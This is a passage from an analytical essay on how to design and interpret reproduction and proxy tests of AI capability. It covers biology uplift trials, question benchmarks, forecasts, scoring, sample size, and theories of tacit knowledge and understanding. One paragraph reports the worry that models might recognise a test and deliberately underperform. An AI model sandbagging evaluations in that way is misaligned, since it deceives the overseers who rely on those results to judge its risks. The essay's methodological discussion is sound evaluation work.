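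The multiple-choice result depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right (63.3%), and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or only partly answered them. Excluding those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI's method gives a cautious upper limit, but a reader who saw only the 63.3% would conclude that the model fell well short of the experts.

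Astra missed the threshold on one short-answer test, ProtocolQA, but passed it on the other, TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA covers errors in common published procedures, while scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench from procedures they had used themselves and that are not available online. One would expect the opposite result, since a model trained on public text should do better against experts on published procedures. The tests used different experts and different kinds of errors, so the results don't show that Astra is better at unwritten knowledge, but they do make it hard to treat the two scores as measures of a single troubleshooting ability.

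As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, and says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. It is considering retiring the multiple-choice set and TroubleshootingBench because models may be close to the highest scores these tests can usefully measure. The tests were most informative when models failed them, since a model that knew less than experts seemed unlikely to replace an expert. Even that inference could be wrong, because a novice might need only basic advice.

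It also assumes that the model is trying to do well. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version had slipped slightly on the biology tests for this level of capability, which OpenAI calls High, but had made small net progress on the tests for the more dangerous Critical level. Mowshowitz worried that models might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, though the slip itself is not evidence that this happened.

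### Can a written question test tacit knowledge?

Anyone who writes a question with an answer key has to put the answer into words, so the knowledge in the key is explicit, at least to the writer. A model that gives the right answer has shown that it has explicit knowledge too.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an extreme case. Under the heading "Formal and Tacit Knowledge", it describes a test whose answers were already in print. The questions typically require access to a particular scientific paper, and scores rose dramatically when models could search a collection containing the papers.

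VCT and TroubleshootingBench are better because they are meant to test knowledge that is hard to find in print. Much of it is probably relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but usually don't. Someone could write a question about the TEA laser's short wire today, but probably not in 1971. The answer to a question about the sapphire experiment could be that the thread had too much grease on it, but a person who knew this would still have to learn what the right amount felt like.

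Questions with images are a partial exception, because the answer can be written down even if the skill needed to reach it can't. A virologist may recognise unhealthy cells in a new picture without being able to say how, much like Polanyi's doctor diagnosing a disease. Leaving out the images means the test no longer covers this skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the text questions in a 279-question version of VCT, which excludes 172 questions with images.

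AI may also help make explicit some of the knowledge that experts cannot express. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using models to study experts' decisions and turn the patterns into written steps for novices. This requires a record of what the experts did, which would contain little information about things like the feel of a greased thread.

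### Novices answering questions with AI

Scoring a model on its own doesn't measure how well people can use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each, under one of these two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

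After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds. A 5% chance has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is a chance of about 18%.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also scored higher than the experts on a similar test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

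AI made no clear difference to scores on a long virology design problem, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models could help less because participants then had to interpret information rather than find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the test needs repeating.

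The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This seriously limits how well the questions can predict laboratory work, because a novice can get a question right by copying the model's answer, but someone still has to carry out a procedure after the model has explained it.

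The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, some participants had tested AI models before, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The study is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but Zhang and colleagues say that AI's effect in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

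### What forecasters expected

Expert forecasts are the most distant proxy, since nobody attempts any part of the task. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and the rates the trial's planners had assumed. The biosecurity experts' medians, not shown, fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

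| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters' main mistake was overestimating the AI group's success rate. If the true rate had been 27%, four or fewer successes would have been almost impossible. The internet group's result was more compatible with a true rate of 12%, which would produce five or fewer successes in a sample of that size about 9% of the time.

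Parry and colleagues found that virologists made the least accurate forecasts. This is true of the success rates, but the virologists may have been about right about the effect of AI while badly overestimating novices in general. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. Active Site's pooled analysis put the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial doesn't rule out the superforecasters' ratio either.

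The effect on question scores was much larger. Novices with AI scored more than five times as high on VCT as those without it, using models from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. Ratios can look large when the starting score is close to guessing, and the two studies used different people and tasks. Even so, a prediction of the laboratory results based on the VCT improvement would have been far too high.

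After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their expectations. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts may now be too low, since AI scores on question sets have risen faster than most forecasters expected. One trial can't show whether forecasters usually overestimate how much AI helps, though they tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science.

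### Checking a proxy against the full task

The regular laboratory trials that METR proposes would be a chance to check a proxy properly, roughly as follows:

1. Before collecting any results, the testers write down which full task the proxy stands for and what they expect each score to mean.
2. They recruit the kind of people whose success they want to predict and randomly assign them to different AI models or to no AI.
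3. Participants take the proxy test with the same help that they will have in the full task. If the questions might teach them something useful, a separate random sample takes the test instead.
4. Participants attempt the full task, and people who don't know their proxy scores or which help they had judge the results.
5. The testers compare the uplift on the proxy with the uplift on the full task for each model.
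6. They use the relationship to predict the result for a new model, and then run another trial to see whether the prediction was right.

The fifth step needs several models. Suppose three models raise novices' question scores by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and their laboratory success rates by 1, 2 and 12 points. The question scores rank the models correctly, but a developer who had tested only the first two in the laboratory would have predicted an uplift of 3 points for the third. The error would matter most for the strongest model, because that is likely to be the one that worries the developer most.

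A correlation between proxy scores and laboratory success across models can also be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Even scores on a history or chess test might rise along with laboratory success. Testers could include an unrelated test for comparison, or choose models with similar general ability but different proxy scores. If the virology questions predict laboratory success no better than chess problems do, they probably measure general ability, as Sternberg's critics suspected the workplace inventories did.

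## Scoring, comparison groups and sample size

Testers can check a proxy against the full task only if they can score the full task properly. They have to decide what counts as a successful copy, who judges it, how much credit a partial success gets and whose results to compare it with. The same piece of work can count as a success or a failure depending on these decisions, so testers should make them before they see any results.

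### What counts as the same thing

A copy can match the original in its output, its function or its mechanism. With early stone flakes, a tester scoring output would measure the flakes. Those from Snyder and colleagues' experiment would get a mixed result, because their edge angles matched the ancient ones but their striking surfaces were shallower. A tester scoring function would check only whether a flake can cut a rope. A tester scoring mechanism would reject even a flake that cut well if the participant had made it by throwing the stone instead of striking it, assuming that early toolmakers struck theirs.

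MirrorCode requires the same output, down to the wording of error messages, so a copy that corrects one of the original's bugs can fail. Neither MirrorCode nor ProgramBench scores a copy's internal design, which can be very different from the original's. In *ProgramBench*, the median copy among those that passed at least 75% of the tests had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass them all and still be too slow to use.

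The standard for success should depend on the question. If the tester wants to know whether a group could obtain a dangerous technology, the main criterion is usually whether the result works, because a weapon with an unusual design can still be dangerous. If the claim is that an AI system could have discovered general relativity, the system has to produce the theory or an equivalent one, not just accurate predictions of the planets' positions.

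### Who judges

An instrument or a computer is the best judge if it can measure what the tester cares about. When people have to judge, they shouldn't know which group a piece of work came from, and at least two of them should judge it independently. The rate at which they agree can look better than it is. If two judges each approve 90% of copies at random, they will agree 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

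Testers also make judgements about the participants. In the Active Site trial, a committee of three who did not know which participants had used AI decided who had attended enough sessions to count as having followed the full programme. This prevented the researchers from leaving out people whose results they disliked, even unintentionally.

### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar at the University of Maryland was detecting gravitational waves about seven times a day. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on Collins's account, six other experiments failed to find the waves. Weber criticised all six, and his critics found fault with five of them.

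A failed copy of an experiment can mean that the copy was bad or that the original claim was false. Physicists looking for gravitational waves could not tell which without knowing whether their new detectors worked, and they could not judge a detector by its results without knowing whether there were waves to find. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He found that the physicists relied partly on things like the experimenter's reputation, the size of the laboratory and nationality, and concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that scientists may use poor criteria even when better ones are available.

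Calibration was one better criterion. Some of Weber's critics tested their detectors with an electrical pulse of known strength and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Collins argued that this need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that an electrical pulse affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. The philosopher Allan Franklin criticised Collins's account in *How to Avoid the Experimenter's Regress* (1994). Collins replied that he had never claimed Weber's critics were irrational or replication was impossible. Franklin and Collins disagree less than it first appears, because a determined scientist can always question a calibration, though the objection may be weak.

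The regress ends when people agree on what the correct result is. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, wrote that after physicists accepted a detection made in September 2015, they could judge later experiments by their results. Laser builders could do this from the start, because a working TEA laser would make concrete smoke, as Collins told Jomisko (2013) in *Harry's Code*. A laser that didn't was a failed attempt and cast no doubt on the Canadian original.

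Many targets fall between the laser and the gravitational-wave detector. The Glasgow team could measure the Q of sapphire, but a low value might mean a bad suspension, a bad crystal or an exaggerated Russian claim. Results are harder to judge when psychologists repeat one another's studies. *Replication after Collins (2025)*, which is based on observing them at work, reports that they have to consider what should count as the same experiment and the same result. These difficulties are another reason to choose a target that somebody has already made with the same materials, and to agree on a sign of success beforehand.

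### All-or-nothing scoring

The more tests a copy has to pass, the harder it is to get a perfect score. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each tested behaviour right, and the tests are independent. With 1,000 tests, its chance of passing them all is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

ProgramBench has far more tests for some programs than for others, so work of the same quality would have very different chances of a perfect score depending on the program.

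| Number of tests | Chance of passing all of them |
|---|---|
| 224 (the fewest in ProgramBench) | 80% |
| 770 (the median) | 46% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 14,645 (the most) | Less than 1 in 2 million |

Real tests are not independent, because one fault often breaks many of them at once. This clustering of failures makes a perfect score more likely than the table shows for the same average pass rate.

The best AI copies of gotree in MirrorCode passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they do nearly everything the original does, and "unsolved" describes them poorly. If an agent had that success rate on each independent test, it would get a perfect score 37% of the time, so gotree could have counted as solved with a little luck. But Epoch AI mentions only one failed test for these copies. If they all failed the same test, the model probably kept missing a particular behaviour, and another attempt might have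 failed in the same way.

The share of tests passed can also make a copy look better than it is. If a program has 40 commands and the same number of tests for each, a copy missing one command could pass 97.5% of the tests and count as nearly rebuilt under ProgramBench's 95% standard. The ProgramBench team warns that the share is useful only for comparing models, because a single failure can reveal a fundamental flaw. For example, a compression program that occasionally destroys a file is useless however many other tests it passes. A report should therefore give the number of perfect copies, the share of tests passed and a description of the failures.

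### Milestones

Counting only finished targets treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started, while milestones distinguish the two. In the Active Site trial, each task had an easier milestone as well as a final standard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that more people with AI than without it reached the milestone on each task except virus production, where slightly fewer did. These milestones came fairly late and missed much of the early progress, so the researchers also looked at 22 smaller steps.

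Scoring early progress can be misleading, because that progress may not lead to success. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A milestone for submitting a request would have shown a benefit that didn't bring anyone closer to finishing the task. Panchekha's test of Kepler's discovery could have had a similar problem. If he had scored the model on how closely it fitted the data, its score would probably have risen as it added more circles, even though the correct answer was an ellipse.

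A good milestone is a step that every successful route must include, and the tester should check that the participant did it correctly. It also helps to record whether participants who reach the milestone go on to finish the task. Suppose 40 people with AI and 20 without it reach a milestone, and 10 in each group finish the task. The AI helped more people reach the milestone, but it didn't help more people finish in the time available.

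### Keeping the comparison group separate

To measure uplift, testers need a comparison group that does not use the aid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that people in this group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which makes the aid look less useful than it is. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate will be about 25%, and the measured uplift will be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

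Dropouts can also distort the comparison if discouraged participants leave one group more often than the other, because the people who remain are no longer comparable. Active Site's main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. Twelve were in the internet group and 13 in the AI group, so dropouts are unlikely to have affected the main result much.

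### How many participants

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When success is rare, a trial needs a surprisingly large number of people. The approximate number per group, for 80% power and a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a new trial would need

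n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

people in each group, or about 634 altogether. Active Site had 76 and 77. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and is what Active Site used, would still need about 250 per group.

Active Site's planners calculated the sample size correctly but used the wrong success rates. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, which required about 75 people per group. They assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, close to the actual 55%, but that 58.5% would succeed at molecular cloning, when only 18% did. Because participants had to succeed at all three core tasks, this one error left the trial much less able to detect an effect than planned. The researchers later calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

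Making the task easier can cost much less than recruiting hundreds more people. A trial needs only about 39 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%. A pilot with a few dozen people would help the testers find a task that is neither too hard nor too easy, but it would add to the cost.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical power matters less when researchers mainly want to observe how people use AI, and that no formula gives the best size for such a study. They accept that a larger study will catch more of the important problems. If a certain kind of bad advice affects 10% of users, researchers who watch five users have a 41% chance of seeing it at least once, and those who watch 30 have a 96% chance.

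A small study in which everyone fails cannot rule out a substantial success rate. If ten people try and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time.

Repeating a test on an AI system is easier than recruiting people, but repetition doesn't replace a variety of targets. Epoch AI runs each task on its MirrorCode leaderboard three times in each of two programming languages, which gives 90 attempts at only 15 programs. If a model always solved about half of the programs and never solved the others, the standard error of its score would be about 13 percentage points, however often Epoch AI repeated the tasks. The choice of programs could therefore easily make a model's score modestly different from what it would achieve on other software.

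### Time, money and repeated attempts

The same model can score higher if the tester spends more on it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compared single agents with teams on ProgramBench, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for every agent. In each team, a lead agent gave parts of the work to several others. The teams did better but cost three to seven times as much.

How a team spent the money also made a difference. The researchers measured this with the formula

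(team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

When the lead agent used the other agents only to explore the program and plan the copy, each additional $100 raised the score by 3.8 points. When it also used them to write and check the code, each additional $100 raised the score by only 1.4 points. The two kinds of team scored about the same, but the first kind cost half as much. This advantage may not apply to other tasks. On a benchmark that already supplied the layout of the code, help with writing the code was more useful than help with planning.

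Epoch AI points out that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. A model that fails at that price might succeed with $1,000. Testers can show how much the budget matters by reporting scores at several spending levels, and they should say whether agents ran out of money or stopped on their own.

Additional attempts also raise the chance of at least one success, as in the study of forgotten algorithms. Whether an agent should get credit for this depends on whether it could recognise the success. A laser builder can keep trying until the laser makes concrete smoke, which shows that it works. But an agent that never sees the tests may not know which of its attempts is best, so counting only the best one credits it with a choice it may not have been able to make. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over the three attempts.

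### Weak prompts and poor tools

An agent may fail because the tester set it up badly. In some ProgramBench teams, the lead agent could continue working while the others explored the program. With only minimal instructions, it often acted on incomplete results or finished the task before the others reported back. These teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. The difference disappeared when more detailed instructions told the lead to collect every report first.

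Testers call the work of getting a model to do its best "elicitation". When people use the model, they do some of this work themselves, and their results vary widely. Participants in the Active Site trial each used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million.

A failure is more convincing if the testers tried hard to find good prompts and tools. They should develop these on separate tasks, or they may adapt the prompt to the answers. They should also check that the prompt doesn't contain hints. The step-by-step hints in the study of forgotten algorithms greatly raised success rates but left much less for the models to discover.

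### Human baselines

People and AI systems work at such different speeds and costs that it is hard to give them equal conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to make its near-perfect copy of gotree. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. An engineer limited to 14 hours would have done only a small part of the work, and a budget of $251 would have covered only two and a half hours at $100 an hour.

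Comparing people and AI systems at equal time or equal cost is reasonable when deciding whether to hire an engineer or use an AI system. It is a bad way to find out whether the task is possible from the information provided, because people who ran out of time may have been on the right track. Few testers can pay somebody to work on one problem for 17 weeks, so testers often stop people early or rely on an estimate. In PaperBench, people scored 41% after 48 hours, but that doesn't show how well they would have done in a month. Recording everyone's score at several points would at least show whether they were still improving when the test ended.

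### What a report should state

Medical researchers use a standard called CONSORT to decide what a report of a randomised trial should include, and Active Site says that its trial meets the 2025 version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier version of CONSORT, along with related standards for trials of AI in medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks testers to explain how they defined and recruited novices and what effects their study had the power to detect. A report of a reproduction test should state:

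1. The question, the target, and the evidence that someone can make the target with the materials provided.
2. Everything the agent received, everything the testers withheld, and how they checked for leakage.
3. The standard for success and when the testers chose it. If they changed it, the report should explain why and say whether they had already seen the results.
4. Who or what judged the work, what the judges knew about its origin, and how often they agreed.
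5. For human participants, what counted as naive, how the testers recruited them, their education and experience, and how the testers paid them.
6. For AI systems, the exact model, settings, prompts and tools, whether safeguards were on, and how the testers counted refusals.
7. The limits on time, money and attempts for each group, and what feedback participants got along the way.
8. What the comparison group could use, any known breaches of the rules, and how the analysis treated people who dropped out.
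9. The planned sample size, the success rates behind it, and the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect.
10. The number of successes and attempts in each group, with a range of uncertainty, and separate figures for first attempts and milestones.
11. How the failed attempts went wrong, with examples.
12. Which analyses the testers planned in advance and which they added after seeing the data.

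## What success and failure show about understanding

A well-run test can establish whether an agent produced the target under known conditions. Many people want to go further and say that an agent who can rebuild something understands it, and that one who can't doesn't.

The best-known version of this idea is "What I cannot create, I do not understand," which was on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988. The board appears in Caltech Archives' photograph *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988). Another line on it, used as the title of McGill Library's *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved*, describes a reproduction test more closely, since the target of such a test is always something that somebody has already done.

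Taken literally, Feynman's line means only that failing to create a thing shows a lack of understanding. It doesn't follow that everyone who can create a thing understands it. Tests of AI systems often rely on this second claim, because people take a successful rebuild as a sign that the model understood what it was doing. There are counterexamples to both claims.

### Regenerating a deleted idea

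Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, turned the idea into a self-test of whether you could regenerate a piece of knowledge if it disappeared from your mind. Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to ask the physicist again.

The test gets stricter as more of the underlying knowledge is removed. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost only the proofs. He was less sure that he would notice the theorem if he lost all knowledge of it, and he left open whether he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof. Designers of reproduction tests also have to decide what knowledge to withhold. With AI models, researchers can delete knowledge almost literally, as in the study that made models forget well-known algorithms.

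*Truly Part Of You* also explains why being able to regenerate an idea might matter. In its example, a shepherd counts sheep by dropping a pebble into a bucket each time a sheep leaves the fold and taking one out each time a sheep returns. An apprentice can copy this perfectly without knowing why it works. But if the apprentice accidentally drops in an extra pebble, only someone who understands the system will know what to do.

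One reader of the essay had worked out the quadratic formula from scratch to help a daughter with algebra, but couldn't tell how far faint memories had guided the work. This is a form of leakage in which the source is the person's own memory. Another reader doubted that any single person had ever invented mathematical proof, since Euclid built on earlier, looser arguments. If that reader is right, the deepest deletions would require an individual to do something that took a community generations.

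Some knowledge is arbitrary, so a person can only look it up or remember it. A third reader gave the example of the Spanish word for "desk", which nobody can derive. Many targets also contain arbitrary details. An agent that understands exactly what a program is for still can't deduce the wording of its error messages, so a test that requires identical wording partly measures how carefully the agent observed the original.

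### Knowing how and knowing why

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that it isn't. He reasoned that if acting intelligently always meant consulting a fact about how to act, then consulting that fact intelligently rather than stupidly would mean consulting another fact, and so on forever. He concluded that know-how is closer to an ability, which people show in what they do.

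Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that know-how is factual knowledge. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. A beginner could watch a cyclist, point, and know that this is a way to ride, but still fall off. So Stanley and Williamson added that the rider must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics suspect that this phrase reintroduces the ability Ryle equated with know-how, which is a reasonable suspicion because Stanley and Williamson said little about what the practical mode is.

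Stanley and Williamson held that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano. If they are right, failing to perform doesn't show a lack of know-how. A follower of Ryle can say something similar, that an ability shows itself only in suitable conditions. On either view, a tester needs to make sure that the conditions were suitable before drawing conclusions from a failure.

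Neither account equates know-how with understanding why something works. The early laser builders knew how to build a laser, whether that is an ability or knowledge that *this* arrangement works, but they didn't know why the capacitor had to be where it was. Many philosophers treat understanding as an ability too, but a different one, which includes being able to say what would happen if some part of the mechanism changed. A successful rebuild is direct evidence of know-how but only indirect evidence of this second ability, and the strength of that indirect evidence depends on how else the agent could have succeeded.

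### People misjudge their own understanding

It would be much easier to ask people whether they understand something, but they are poor judges. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
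2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, on the plots of films, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. So people may judge fairly well whether they can carry out a familiar procedure, but much less well whether they understand a mechanism.

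Researchers have also found the illusion in other groups and subjects. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children, with 48 in each of three school grades. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes an abstract by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, who found it in people's understanding of political policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work lowered people's confidence and moderated their views, but listing reasons for supporting it did not moderate their views. This distinction is useful to a tester because an agent can give many reasons for a design without describing how it works.

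Participants may partly be answering an easier question than the one researchers intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

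Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's understanding more directly. She gave them an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain. Then they tried to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures. The table shows how many people made at least one mistake that would have seriously affected how the bicycle worked.

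| Participants | Number | Wrong in the drawing | Wrong with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

A common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, which would make steering impossible unless the chain could stretch. Nearly all the participants had learned to ride, including 97% of those who rarely or never cycled. The hint about function apparently didn't help, although the second group was not quite comparable with the first. People's ratings of their own knowledge only weakly predicted their mistakes.

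The participants did know something about bicycles, because guessing among the pictures would have produced at least one mistake 98% of the time. The last row of the table also suggests a more charitable explanation for their mistakes. Lawson, quoted in the art magazine Hyperallergic, suggests that people use the world as an "outside memory" and don't store what they can see by looking. Someone assembling a bicycle from parts might soon discover what was wrong with their drawing. The study shows that many people who can ride a bicycle have no accurate mental model of it, but it doesn't show that they couldn't build a bicycle.

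Scientists may also misjudge how well they understand things. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the feeling of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding, and that this could affect research too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that individual scientists have gaps in their understanding, and argues that science succeeds because they use one another's knowledge. AI may make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI model.

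### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment designed to show that a technology can improve without its makers understanding it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight they could slide towards the hub or the rim.

For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping, the acceleration is

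a = g sin θ / (1 + I / mR²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ the slope of the track, m the wheel's mass and R its radius. I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to spin. Moving the weights towards the hub makes I smaller and the wheel faster. An unbalanced wheel can also get a better start if its extra weight is in the right place, so the best design depends on two different principles.

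Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Afterwards, each person looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the predictions did not get better. In a second version, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but this did not produce better wheels. The theories tended to cover only one of the two principles, and people who received such a theory explored less and learned little about the other principle.

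François Osiurak and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2021. In a partial replication, they found that people's understanding of the wheel improved along the chains, and so did the wheel's speed. They concluded that technical reasoning is important in the growth of technology and that people don't simply keep whatever happens to work.

The disagreement matters more for theories of human culture than for interpreting a test. Even if understanding usually improves along with the product, nobody could infer from the wheel's speed how much a particular person understood. The set-up also made it unusually easy to improve the wheel without understanding it. Participants could change only a few things, they got a precise speed after every attempt, and they could return to an earlier arrangement. It is much harder to arrive at a working laser by chance, because a laser produces no beam until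 everything is right.

### Search and memory

Polanyi argued that to recognise a good problem, a person must already have some tacit sense of what would solve it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI. Simon thought nothing tacit was necessary, because a problem is well posed if there is a way to generate candidate solutions and a way to test them. Computers can take this kind of search much further. Systems such as AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, work roughly like this. A trained network proposes steps, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them.

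A checker can confirm that a proof is right without anyone understanding it. Chuma and colleagues give the example of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. In July 2026 somebody used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample in three dimensions that people can verify with a short calculation. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own explanation of it as an exercise. He has also complained that some people who prompt AI models to solve problems can't answer questions about the results or give talks on them. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, wrote that for every AI-generated proof, someone still has to work out how to explain it.

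These cases show that a person can have a correct and original result without understanding it. They don't show whether the model understood it. Simon's generator need not propose steps at random, and a network that proposes good steps from an enormous number of possibilities has learned something about mathematics. Chuma and colleagues similarly say that the test moves the tacit part of the work into the network's weights without removing it.

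Memory is the other common route to success without understanding. It may be hard to distinguish from derivation because an agent can remember only part of a solution. An agent that remembers only that the solution involves ellipses still has to derive most of it, so its success shows real ability, but less than if it had remembered nothing.

### Understanding without success

An agent can also understand the target and still fail. It may lack materials, like a physicist without sapphire, or run out of time, like Einstein in 1914. More than half of the Active Site participants who had a workable plan for molecular cloning still failed to carry it out in the lab. The "puppet method" for stone tools was meant to keep hands-on execution from being an obstacle.

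Missing colleagues are harder to replace. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have only skeletal expectations about how things work and rely on others who know more to fill in the rest. An engineer who helped design an aircraft might understand its wing very well but be unable to build the rest. Testing her alone would measure how much one person can know about the aircraft, which is not usually what we want to know about an engineer or an aircraft company.

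In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins explains that he originally thought of laser builders as joining a way of life, not just receiving information. The term "tacit knowledge" came later, from a referee of his paper, and he has mixed feelings about it because Polanyi was more concerned with the individual. If some knowledge exists only in a community, an isolated agent can't have it, however clever it is or however many documents it receives.

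### Collins's tests of AI models

Collins and Thorne (2026) apply this view to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that new scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small groups of experts and reaches print only later. Knowledge about the laser's short wire spread this way. Models learn mainly from print, so they will seem to get cleverer as people write more down, but there will always be new knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

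Collins and Thorne base part of their argument on a survey of how physicists deal with fringe science. Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard type of detector, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, citing the style, the unfamiliar journal and the author's limited scientific record, among other reasons. Collins and Thorne regard most of these judgements as tacit and think physicists learn them by spending time with other physicists. However, they did not give the paper to a language model, so the survey doesn't show that a model would have judged it differently.

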